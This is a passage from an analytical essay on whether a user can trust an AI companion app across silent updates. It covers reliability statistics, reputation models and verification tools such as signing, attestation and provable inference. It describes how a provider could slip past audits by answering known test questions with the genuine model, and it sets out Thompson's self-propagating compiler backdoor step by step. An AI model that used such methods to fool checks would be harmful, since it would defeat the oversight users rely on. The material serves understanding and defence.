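Mara may go on confiding in the companion after the overnight switch because it still sounds like her friend. That mistake could reveal her debts to a lender. She may make the opposite mistake after the memory fault and stop confiding in it, although her reasons for thinking it discreet are nearly as good as they were. She would then lose a source of comfort, which for some people is a serious loss, as the posts about Replika show.

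Providers have a much stronger incentive to prevent the second mistake. After Replika's update, the number of Reddit posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and users don't ask for refunds over changes they haven't noticed. Concern for users is another reason to prevent it, since De Freitas et al. and Do et al. both advise companies to avoid or soften changes that break the relationship. A company that follows this advice may mean well, and its users will suffer less, but they will also find it harder to tell when their old evidence no longer applies.

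Mara should therefore give more weight to a feeling that the companion has changed than to a feeling that it hasn't. A sense of change is sometimes a false alarm, but users noticed within days when an update made GPT-4o flattering. She would feel that nothing had changed after any update that a competent provider had taken care to make hard to notice.

A provider could instead end the old character openly and introduce the new one as a stranger. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues for deliberate endings and reports that no platform has built them. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss. Mara would grieve, but she would know to be careful about what she told the new character. If the provider had made only a minor correction to the weights, however, this farewell would also mislead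 her, because most of what she had learned about the companion would still be true.

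## What a track record shows when the software may have changed

A track record is the observed history of how an agent has behaved when someone relied on it. Mara has confided in her companion 998 times over two years and, as far as she knows, neither the companion nor its provider has ever used what she said against her. If Ruth had kept 998 confidences, hardly anyone would ask for more evidence that she could be trusted. How strongly the same record supports trusting a companion depends on whether its software stayed the same and, if it didn't, on who changed it and why.

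### If nothing ever changes

Assume for now that the provider never touches the app. Each time Mara confides in it, there is the same unknown chance x that the companion or its provider misuses what she says. If she starts with no idea what x is, she can treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A companion with failure rate x gets through n confidences without a failure with probability (1 − x)^n, so a clean record makes low values of x more believable and high ones less so. Her chance of a failure next time is the average of x, with each value weighted by that probability:

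∫ x(1 − x)^n dx / ∫ (1 − x)^n dx = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession, which goes back to the French mathematician Laplace. After 998 kept confidences it gives 1 in 1,000.

The rule assumes that x is the same every time and that, if Mara knew x, the result of one occasion would not help her predict the next. Real failures often cluster, however. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite earlier results in which small departures from this independence significantly affected cautious estimates. The rule's starting point is also odd, because with n = 0 it gives a new companion a 1 in 2 chance of misusing the first thing it hears. Someone with good reason to think that most apps don't misuse secrets would start with a lower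 estimate, and their estimate would still be lower after counting the same track record.

Mara must also be able to tell when the companion has failed. She would easily notice a loan offer on her screen, but she could miss a quiet sale of her data. If she would find out about only one misuse in ten, she would expect the same clean record from a companion with ten times the rate of misuse, so the estimate rises to 1 in 100.

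Even 1 in 1,000 is less comforting than it sounds. By the same reasoning, the chance that the companion gets through another m confidences without a failure is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

which is exactly one half when n is 998 and m is 999. If Mara goes on confiding at the same rate, it is as likely as not that something will go wrong in the next two years.

Engineers have a worse version of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered systems such as those in airliners, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that for an observer with no prior belief, a period without failure gives only even odds of another period as long. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the system run that long without failure,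 which would take about 114,000 years. An observer with strong prior beliefs could wait less, but their confidence would then come mostly from those beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe before testing that the system will last the million.

Mara doesn't need her companion to be as safe as an airliner. If a system never changes, she can at least improve her estimate of its safety by waiting.

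### After an announced update

When the provider announces a new version, a strict engineer would tell Mara to start counting again from zero. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. They sympathise with the complaint that this is too harsh. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less so, and it is hard to say how much less.

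Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give a cautious answer. Let p be the old system's failure rate, which in the simplest case the assessor knows exactly, and let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. With probability c, the new system fails at most at the old rate p. With probability 1 − c it is worse, and since nothing limits how much worse, the cautious assumption is that it always fails. So the highest failure rate the assessor need expect is

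c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c.

If Mara takes 1 in 1,000 as the old rate, p, and is 95% confident that the update made things no worse, this comes to about 5.1%, or about fifty times the old rate. Nearly all of it comes from her 5% doubt about the update. If she had used the old version for another two years without trouble, and so halved p, the result would have been 5.05%.

It is extreme to assume that a worse version always fails. Littlewood and colleagues set no lower ceiling, but Mara might have grounds for one, for example if a separate filter stopped most messages that pushed financial products. If even a worse version could fail at most 10% of the time, the figure would be

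0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1,

or about 0.6%. That is still six times the old rate, though a good deal easier to live with.

But Mara has only estimated p. Suppose she is 99% sure that the old failure rate was no higher than 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and colleagues derive a version of the bound for this case, which subtracts her 1% doubt from c and so raises the worst case from 5.1% to 6.1%.

After an update, Mara has to think mainly about c, which she can't estimate from her own record. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence she could use instead. If the new system is the old one plus an independent safety monitor, the old one would also have made almost every mistake the new one makes, so confidence can be very high. If the developers repaired a known fault, the new system is probably better, but repairs sometimes introduce new faults, so confidence should reflect how often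 similar repairs have made things worse. If the new system merely comes from a better development method, the evidence concerns the method, and this product may be one of its rare failures.

A new filter that blocks loan offers and changes nothing else resembles the added monitor. Retraining resembles a repair at best. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that c = 0.5 would be a conservative choice for a repair, since programmers succeed more often than they do harm, but that value makes Mara's worst case 50%. The value may not be absurdly pessimistic. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs, after a long history of repairs, reach a point where the next repair is as likely to make things worse as better. OpenAI presumably had high confidence in the update that made GPT-4o flattering. A provider may also count an update as an improvement because it sells more loans.

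Experience with the new version helps quickly at first. With Mara's figures, the same method lowers 5.1% to about 0.3% after only ten kept confidences, because those ten rule out a version that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a version that fails about 9% of the time but happened to keep all ten. More kept confidences bring the figure closer to 0.1%, but never below it, because a cautious assessor always allows that the new version may be exactly as bad as the old one.

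Littlewood and colleagues warn that using beliefs about an old system as the starting point for a new one can give too optimistic a result, even for somebody who is certain that the new system is no worse. Mara would be doing this if she simply added the ten confidences kept since the update to the 998 kept before it, for a total of 1,008. The rule of succession would then give a 1 in 1,010 chance that the next confidence is broken, about a third of the cautious figure.

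A small example shows how their seemingly paradoxical warning comes about. Tom, another user, has had his companion for only a week. He thinks it equally likely that the old version never leaked and that it leaked half the time, and he is certain that the update made it no worse. If he carries these beliefs over unchanged, ten quiet evenings make him almost certain that his companion doesn't leak, because a version that leaks half the time would stay quiet that long only about once in a thousand tries. His expected failure rate drops to 0.05%.

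But perhaps the update improved a leaky old version, which now leaks 10% of the time. This fits everything Tom is certain of. Such a version would get through ten quiet evenings 35% of the time, so those evenings do much less to rule it out, and Tom's expected failure rate is 2.6%, about fifty times higher. A partial repair makes the companion leak less often, but it also makes the remaining fault harder to detect.

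### When nobody announces the change

Mara could allow for each update if she knew when it happened. When updates are silent, she doesn't know how much of her record is about the companion she has now.

Suppose that every day there is a small chance h that the provider replaces the companion with a different one under the same name, and that the old one's conduct reveals nothing about the new one's. Something Mara observed k days ago is then relevant only if no replacement has happened since, which has probability (1 − h)^k. If she gives each day's evidence that weight, her whole record is worth

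1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … = 1/h days

at most, however long she has been keeping it.

If the software is replaced every 60 days on average, h is 1/60, and two years of evidence count only as much as about 60 days. Evidence from six weeks ago has lost half its weight, and evidence from a year ago has lost nearly all of it. Mara confides in the app about 82 times in 60 days, so the rule of succession gives 1 in 84 instead of 1 in 1,000. A third year with the app would add almost nothing to the total weight of evidence.

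This calculation is an illustration, not an established formula for companions. Nobody outside the provider knows h, and a real provider doesn't make changes at a constant rate. The rate of 1/60 is a little higher than that of GPT-4o's major updates, of which there were five in its first year, but none of those was a complete replacement. If each change left 80% of the old evidence relevant, two years would count for about 274 days. The calculation also leaves out evidence from the clean record. If most replacements were bad enough for Mara to notice, two quiet years would be evidence that few had happened, and her old evenings would deserve more weight. But the quiet years wouldn't be evidence against a replacement she couldn't notice, such as one that still asked politely about her mother.

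A provider could restore much of the evidence Mara loses here by publishing dated notices of every change. If she knew that nobody had altered the software since March, every evening since then would count fully as evidence of how it behaves now. She would have to trust the notices unless she had a technical test that detects changes.

### When the provider chooses the moment

All these calculations treat failure as accidental, but a provider that wants to profit from Mara's secrets can choose when to act, as the stranger could with Ruth's pills.

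Economists study this situation with models of reputation, which *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) surveys. In its main example, a firm decides how hard to work and a customer decides whether to place a customised order, which is worth placing only if the firm works hard. A customised order earns the firm 2 if it works hard and 3 if it slacks, so in a single sale it would slack. The customer knows this and buys the standard product instead, which earns the firm only 1. But if customers deal with the firm repeatedly and think there is even a small chance that it is the kind that always works hard, a patient firm does better by working hard until they trust it.

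A committed firm and a calculating one can behave identically, so a firm's record may not show which kind it is. *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (Phelan, 2001) includes such a case. Its governments are either good and always tax lightly, or bad and free to confiscate everything people produce. If a government's type never changes, a bad government that cares enough about the future behaves exactly like a good one forever. The public's opinion of it never changes, because people would see the same good conduct from either type.

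Phelan's main model is closer to Mara's position. In it, a good government may turn bad, or a bad one good, without anyone seeing the change. Bad governments can't always behave well, because if people expected good conduct even from them, confiscating wouldn't damage their reputation, so they would confiscate. They can't always confiscate either, because then a single act of restraint would earn them an excellent reputation, which would give them a reason to hold back. So bad governments confiscate at random. The public's trust grows a little with each period without a confiscation, and once everyone trusts the government, a bad one confiscates with certainty.

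Suppose a government has a 1% chance each period of changing from good to bad or from bad to good, and people produce only if the risk of confiscation is no more than 20%. Under Phelan's equations, a confiscation is followed by 14 quiet periods before everyone produces again. At that point there is still an 11% chance that the government is bad, in which case it confiscates immediately. If it doesn't, it must have been good, and the risk for the next period drops to 1%, the chance that it has changed since. The risk stays at 1% however many more quiet periods follow, because any government that turned bad would confiscate at the first opportunity.

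If Mara's provider resembles these governments, her two quiet years are good evidence that the people in charge last week were decent, but no evidence about whether those people are still in charge.

The comparison has limits. Phelan also describes an equilibrium, possible under some conditions, in which a government that has won full trust never abuses it, because it would then have to start again with none. Whether a government betrays the public therefore depends partly on how the public would respond. Companion users who would badly miss their companions may find it hard to withdraw their trust after a betrayal.

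Everyone also notices a confiscation, whereas a loan offer that seems to draw on Mara's secrets might be a coincidence. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) examine firms whose type never changes and whose customers see only unreliable signs of what the firm did. They prove that such a firm can't permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be in its interest if customers knew its type. Once customers are nearly convinced that the firm is honest, one bad sign hardly affects their opinion, so the firm loses almost nothing from a small lapse. But it then has the same reason to lapse again, and the signs eventually add up and reveal its type.

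This is bad for Mara in the short run, because she is the kind of convinced customer who explains away a bad sign.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if something keeps renewing customers' uncertainty. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012), hidden replacement of the firm does this, as in Phelan's model. If replacement is rare enough and the firm patient enough, then under fairly general conditions the firm can earn about as much as if it could publicly commit to the conduct of its choice, whatever has happened before. Customers never become certain about the firm, so it still has reason to impress them.

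So the hidden changes that make Mara's record poor evidence about the software may also help give the provider a continuing reason to behave well. I would not rely on this much in her case, because the result of Ekmekci and colleagues guarantees only a minimum for what the firm earns, not how it treats any particular customer.

### A reputation for sale

A new owner can also buy a good record. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name, which sums up their reputation. When customers can't see changes of ownership, there are always buyers for names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy names with good reputations.

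Honest owners can't outbid dishonest ones for a good name, even though they will look after it. If only honest owners bought good names, customers would pay extra to any firm that had one. The name would then be worth more to a dishonest owner than to an honest one, because the dishonest owner has worse prospects without it. In Mara's case, the sale would include the companion's name, its dry manner and everything it has stored about her. Its two years of discretion make that package more valuable, perhaps most of all to a buyer who intends to disclose what she told it.

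*The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) finds that owners close to retirement work as hard as young ones when they can sell their firm's name, because a lapse would lower the price. It also finds that society can be worse off if customers see the sales. A rule that forced companion apps to announce every change of owner might therefore make a good name harder to sell and give the present owner less reason to protect it. The announcement still seems worth having for a user who has already told the app about her debts, because she would at least learn that the track record she relied on was a previous owner's.

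### Small secrets and large ones

Most of what people tell a companion is worth nothing to anyone else. In the earlier loan-offer calculation, a sales pitch cost the provider an average of $18 in lost subscriptions. A purely opportunistic provider would therefore not exploit anything a user confided that could earn it less than $18, and an honest provider would not exploit anything a user confided at all.

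Say that 995 of Mara's 998 confidences were of this cheap kind, such as complaints about the neighbours or worries about a haircut. Both kinds of provider would have kept every one of them, so the evidence multiplies the odds that hers is honest by

P(995 kept | honest) / P(995 kept | opportunistic) = 1/1,

which leaves them exactly where they were. Only the three valuable secrets can help her to tell the two apart. For three kept confidences, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 5 chance of a failure next time. That is a harsh estimate because it starts from complete ignorance, but the other 995 can't soften it. Even the three count only if the provider had some way of making money from them at the time. If no lender had yet offered a commission, it was never tempted.

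Littlewood and Strigini warn that tests predict a program's reliability only if they are statistically representative of real use. Reliability always depends on the conditions a program works in, and when they wrote, nobody could test a program in one setting and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

The stakes can rise even if nobody touches the software. Littlewood and colleagues note that their bound applies equally well to an old system in new conditions, with c as the confidence that the new conditions are no harder. Their example is the inertial platform of the Ariane IV rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane V because they believed its new task would be no more demanding. They were wrong, and the first Ariane V was lost within a minute of launch. If Mara left her husband, his lawyer would take an interest in the list of debts she had hidden from him. Even if the companion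 were unchanged, its two years of discretion would come from a time when hardly anyone wanted to know about those debts.

One occasion when misconduct would have been profitable provides more evidence about a provider than hundreds when it wouldn't. Mara might learn from a former employee that her provider turned down a lucrative deal with a lender. If an honest provider would refuse such a deal 95% of the time and an opportunistic one 5% of the time, the refusal multiplies the odds that Mara's provider is honest by 19. But users seldom hear about deals a company refused, and a company that advertises its refusals may be choosing the ones that cost it little.

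### A million other users

If a million people have each confided in the same app as often as Mara has, their combined record contains nearly a billion confidences. A naive use of the rule of succession would then put the chance of a failure at about one in a billion.

Some of that extra confidence is justified, because so many users meet situations that Mara never will. Some are bankrupt, some have spouses who read their phones, and some try to trick the companion into repeating what it knows. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Mara would never encounter a fault like that, but a million people using the app for an hour a day would together encounter it about every six weeks.

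A large group of users would also discover a bad update sooner than one person would. If a new version misused one conversation in 10,000, Mara, who has one conversation an evening, would wait 27 years on average to see it happen. Among a million users with the same habit, about a hundred would see it on the first day. People found out about the flattering version of GPT-4o in roughly this way.

The billion confidences provide much less evidence about changes that affect everyone at once than their number suggests. The users' companions share one set of weights, one system prompt and one provider. A million users accumulated 60 million days of experience over 60 days, but the provider had only 60 days on which it could have decided to start using everyone's secrets. Someone who began with no idea how likely that decision was would put the chance of it happening tomorrow at 1 in 62, whether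 the app had a million users or one.

Littlewood and Strigini make the same objection to relying on backup systems. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions won't all fail together. In experiments this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because different teams make similar mistakes and find the same problems hard. A million copies of one companion all run the same program, so they are even less independent than versions written by separate teams.

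Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes out of service a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. AT&T traced the outage to a flaw in software it had installed throughout its long-distance network a few weeks before. The switches' excellent combined record had come from earlier software.

The pooled record can also mislead Mara when the provider changes the companion for only a few people. If the companion pitched loans only to users who had confided a debt, nobody else would see the pitch. The users who did see it would be the least inclined to complain in public, because they would have to mention the debt to explain what the companion had done.

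## Verifying which system is running and what it will do

Mara's provider could email her tomorrow to say that it has changed nothing since she first mentioned the debts. She might want to check that tonight's companion is the version she knew and that it will behave well. Engineers have good methods for checking which version is running, some of which date only from November 2026, but hardly any for checking how it will behave.

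### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, usually 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same string, while changing a single weight in a model file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so two people can check that they have the same model by comparing these strings.

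A digital signature adds evidence of who published the file. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced an open-source tool that signs models of any format and size. The tool lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue to the same standard. To check a download, the user's computer verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results. A computer that hashes a gigabyte per second needs a minute to hash a 60-gigabyte model.

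The user still has to trust whoever holds the signing key, and everything that happened to the model before they signed it. Google (2025) recommends signing models during training, but the guarantee this provides depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy.

Signatures also only help people who have the files. If Mara ran an openly available model on her own computer, with her own system prompt and notes, she could verify all of it, and nobody could change it without breaking into her computer. But her app runs on the provider's servers and sends her only text, so the provider could sign one model and run another. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes the model names in such services as "claims rather than cryptographic attestations".

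A public log makes it harder for a provider to hide a release or deny it later. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, records signatures in a log called Rekor, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. Such a log is append-only, so nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. The usual design hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating this until a single hash, the root, depends on every entry. Altering an old entry would change the root. To show that a release is in a log of a million entries, the operator needs to send only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Somebody has to keep comparing roots, though, or the operator could show different logs to different people.

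A log records what a provider has released, which may not be what the provider is running. xAI's public copy of Grok's prompts, for example, did not include the old instructions that came back into use in July 2025.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about which software it has loaded, ties the public record to the running system. The best-known system that uses it for AI is Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone.

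1. When a server starts, a protected part of its chip hashes the software that it loads.
2. The chip signs these hashes with a key that Apple certified when it built the server.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the hashes in a public, append-only log.
4. If they match a logged release, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. If they don't match, it sends nothing.

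The last step makes this more than a publicity measure. If xAI's users had reached Grok through such a system, and the attestation had covered the prompt, their phones would have blocked the connection on the night the old instructions came back.

Apple also publishes the software itself for outside researchers to inspect, within 90 days of logging a release. Its servers receive no information about who is asking, so nobody can send one user's requests to a machine running altered software. The same design would help protect companion users against changes aimed at a few people. A companion could still identify users with debts from what they write and treat them differently, but the code for this would have to be in a release that everyone gets and researchers can examine.

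A companion could not copy the design exactly, because Apple's servers delete everything about a request once they have answered it. Mara's notes would have to stay on her phone, which would send the relevant ones with each message. That might be an improvement, since the provider would no longer have a memory store to search or sell.

Apple guarantees privacy but doesn't guarantee that a model's character will stay the same. It can log a new model at any time, and its devices will accept it. A companion app could go further if the user's phone stored the hash of the version she knew and asked her before accepting another. Nothing covered by the hash could then change without her knowledge. The provider could still switch off the old version, leaving her to choose between the new one and none.

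Attestation requires little computation per reply, because the chip signs a short statement rather than proving each calculation. But users must trust the company that designed the chip and looks after its keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current systems give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are typically unsuitable for the largest models. Apple originally made both the chips and the software for Private Cloud Compute. In 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* reports that attestation for the most sensitive components now rests on at least two independent vendors. One dishonest chip maker therefore could not deceive a phone alone, though Apple still decides which software its devices accept.

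### Proving that a model produced a reply

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash, and sends each reply with a proof that the committed weights produced it. A proof that reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

Checking such a long calculation without repeating it sounds impossible, but there is an old trick for the commonest step in it, the multiplication of large tables of numbers (matrices). Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Multiplying A by B again would take 125 billion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

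A × (B × r) = C × r,

which takes 75 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near two billion, a wrong C passes at most about once in two billion tries. Modern systems extend this kind of random check to every step of the model, and design it so that the checker doesn't need the weights. They derive the random numbers from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, so the provider can't pick convenient ones.

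These proofs have recently become much faster. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves replies from Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one graphics processor (GPU). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. Proving a reply still takes at least 72 times as much GPU time as producing it.

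Anthropic's team also proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so users must trust that they do. By default, FlashProve checks only whether a single token was the model's most probable choice. A companion picks its words partly at random, and FlashProve does not check that random choice.

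This last criticism comes from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system. Sable proves every token of a reply, including the random choices, which depend on a number supplied by the user. For a model with 32 billion parameters, proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents' worth of computing. If Mara sends ten messages an evening and each needs a sequence of that length, the proofs cost about $19 a month, nearly twice the $10 subscription assumed earlier. Her phone would also have to download 1.3 gigabytes of proofs every evening.

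Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so for now they suit open models and auditors. The system also proves only exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas normal models use rounded decimals whose last digits depend on the hardware. Before Mara's provider could prove that her companion never changes, it would therefore have to switch the companion to a whole-number version of its model. On a standard text, the most probable next token from a whole-number version differed from the original model's at 13.7% of positions, though its scores on two tests of knowledge and arithmetic were within two points of the original's.

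*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by checking random samples of the model's normal calculations and allowing for rounding. Its commitment also covers hidden system prompts and the rule for choosing words. However, it is designed to catch providers that save money by secretly using a cheaper model, which would affect most of a reply. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass, while a companion needs only one sentence to recommend a loan. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work, and one sentence in a long reply could still go undetected. The system is also slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

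One way to save money is to check only some replies. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to its model in advance, keeps about a kilobyte of data per token and has to justify randomly chosen replies later. If auditors check a share q of replies and the provider cheats on m of them, it escapes with probability

(1 − q)^m.

If each reply has a 1% chance of being checked, a provider that cheats on 300 replies has about a 5% chance of going undetected, while one that cheats on a single reply has a 99% chance. Random checks therefore deter a provider from secretly using a cheaper model for everyone, but do little to protect a user from a single piece of well-timed bad advice.

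The methods also differ in which parts of a companion they cover.

| Method | Weights | System prompt and filters | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed release | Yes, for someone who holds the files | Only if the publisher signs them too | No |
| Public log | What the provider released, which may not be what it runs | Only if the provider logs them | No |
| Attestation | Yes | Yes, if the server loads them as part of the attested software | The rules for using notes, but not whether the notes are true |
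| Sable | Yes | The prompt, if the user can see it, but not the filters | The notes, if the user can see them |
| Song's design | Yes, within the tolerance | Hidden prompts too, but a separate filter model needs its own commitment | Links between turns, but a model that summarises old chats needs its own commitment |

None of these proofs shows that the model's inputs are true. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a malicious provider could run the right model but feed it invented results from tools such as a web search. If Mara's companion looked up loans for her, the provider could give it a list with only one lender, and the proof of its reply would still be valid.

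### Detecting a change from the replies alone

Most companion users have no attestations or proofs and can examine only the system's replies. They can still detect some changes by asking the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers statistically.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a problem with two samples. One sample of replies comes from a trusted copy of the model and the other from the service under test. A formula scores how similar any two replies are, for instance by counting the positions at which they have the same character. The test then computes

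average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them.

If one model wrote both samples, the difference between them should be close to zero, because its replies resemble each other as much across the samples as within them. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% over a range of alterations, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). It was the only defence against dishonest providers in that survey that customers could use without the provider's help.

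Users of a closed model have no trusted copy to compare it with, so they can only compare its replies with its past ones. Mara would need to have collected a sample before the change, under the same conditions. Her old conversations are little use for this, since she never asked the same thing twice in the same context. If she asked her companion a fixed set of questions every week, it might save notes about them and answer differently as a result. She could use a fresh account each time, but then she would be testing the version that new customers get.

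Fingerprinting needs less text. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the tester asks questions with one-word answers and records how often the model gives each answer. A few hundred tokens are enough for one check, but the tester again needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. The paper also considers providers that recognise published test questions and send them to the genuine model, while sending all other questions to a cheaper one.

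*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Its test used the probabilities that some services report for each possible next token, which companion apps don't show. It found 37 suspected changes affecting 29 of the models. The researchers asked some of the providers about these changes, and two declined to give details, though one of them said it made changes regularly. If the researchers watched every model throughout, they detected at most about 0.6 changes per model a year, a tenth of the rate assumed in the earlier calculation, which was one replacement every 60 days. Companions may well change more often, because the tracked services are for developers, many of whom want a model to stay the same.

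A group of users could do a simpler test without special tools. Suppose they suspect that an update has made their companion refuse more questions, and that the refusal rate on a fixed set of probe questions has risen from 5% to 15%. They want an 80% chance of noticing a rise of that size, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of questions they need to ask before the update, and again afterwards, is about

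n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. This gives

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 = 137.

A slightly more exact formula gives 141, so they should ask about 140 questions before the update and 140 after it. They would expect about 7 refusals before and 21 after.

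Smaller changes are much harder to detect. To notice a rise from 5% to 7%, the group would need about 2,200 questions each time. Frequent testing also produces false alarms, about two or three a year for a group that runs the test every week. If the new version pitched a loan in one of every 1,000 conversations about debt, the group would need about 3,000 such conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

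A positive result doesn't show whether the change was bad or which layer it came from. For example, a new filter that protects children could cause more refusals. Users would still at least know that their older evidence might be out of date.

### Proving that a system will behave well

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in some range, including inputs that nobody has tried. For neural networks, the usual method starts with a range of inputs and works out the range of possible outputs, layer by layer. Take one artificial neuron that computes 2a − b and replaces any negative result with zero. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between

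2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.

If the network raises an alarm only when this output falls below 0.4, no input in the range can trigger the alarm. Two sums are enough to prove this for infinitely many inputs. In a network with many layers, though, the ranges quickly become too wide to be useful, because the method ignores how the neurons depend on one another.

Exact methods follow those dependencies, but each neuron of this kind can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They still verified some properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. One was that the network's advice stays within set limits whenever another aircraft is far away and much slower. Language models are much larger,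 and their inputs are sentences rather than a handful of speeds and angles.

For language models, *BEAVER* offers a more modest guarantee, which covers one prompt and one property, such as never printing an account number. It works through the tree of possible replies, adding up their probabilities. Suppose the replies it has covered have a total probability of 90%, and those that break the rule account for 1%. The chance of a violation must then be between 1% and 11%, because the unexplored replies could all follow the rule or all break it. These bounds are certain for that prompt, but they don't apply to Mara's next message, which will be a new prompt.

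Ordinary software is a different matter. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to require years of expert effort. Much of a companion app is ordinary software, including the code that stores notes and decides who can read them. Part of what Mara means by discretion can be written as a property of that code. For any two memory stores M and M′ that differ only in her secrets,

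data sent to advertisers given M = data sent to advertisers given M′.

If this held, advertisers could learn nothing about her debts from the data, because they would receive exactly the same data if she had none.

The same rule would ban too much if it covered the companion's advice, although Mara would naturally want it to. She talks about her debts because she wants replies that take them into account, so those replies must depend on her secrets. The rule would have to allow sympathy and good advice about debt but forbid advice that serves a lender, and nobody knows how to define that difference in terms of strings of text.

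A simple rule, such as never mentioning the debts to anyone but Mara, doesn't capture discretion. If she asks her companion to write to a debt adviser, it must break the rule to help her. It could also follow the rule and still tell her husband that this might be a good time to look at the bank statements. Loyalty is even harder to specify, because what Mara wants and what is good for her sometimes differ, and people disagree about which a loyal friend should serve. She might, for example, ask it to help her borrow more to hide what she already owes. However powerful a prover becomes, it has no agreed formal specification of loyalty or discretion to work with.

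Developers could train a second model to judge whether replies are loyal, then try to prove that the companion's replies always pass. This proof would show only that the second model would rate every reply as loyal. A provider that earned commission on loans could train that model too, and teach it to rate replies that promote loans as loyal.

### Trusting an agent by reading its code

Suppose the provider published all its source code and Mara could understand it. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why even this might not be enough. People read and write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into the machine code that computers run. Thompson described the following attack.

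1. He alters a compiler's source code so that whenever the compiler translates the Unix login program, it adds a back door that accepts a password he knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
2. He adds a second alteration, so that whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it puts both alterations into the result.
3. He translates the altered compiler once, installs it and deletes both alterations from the source.

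All the source code is now clean, but the installed compiler still puts both alterations into every new compiler it builds and the back door into every login program. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

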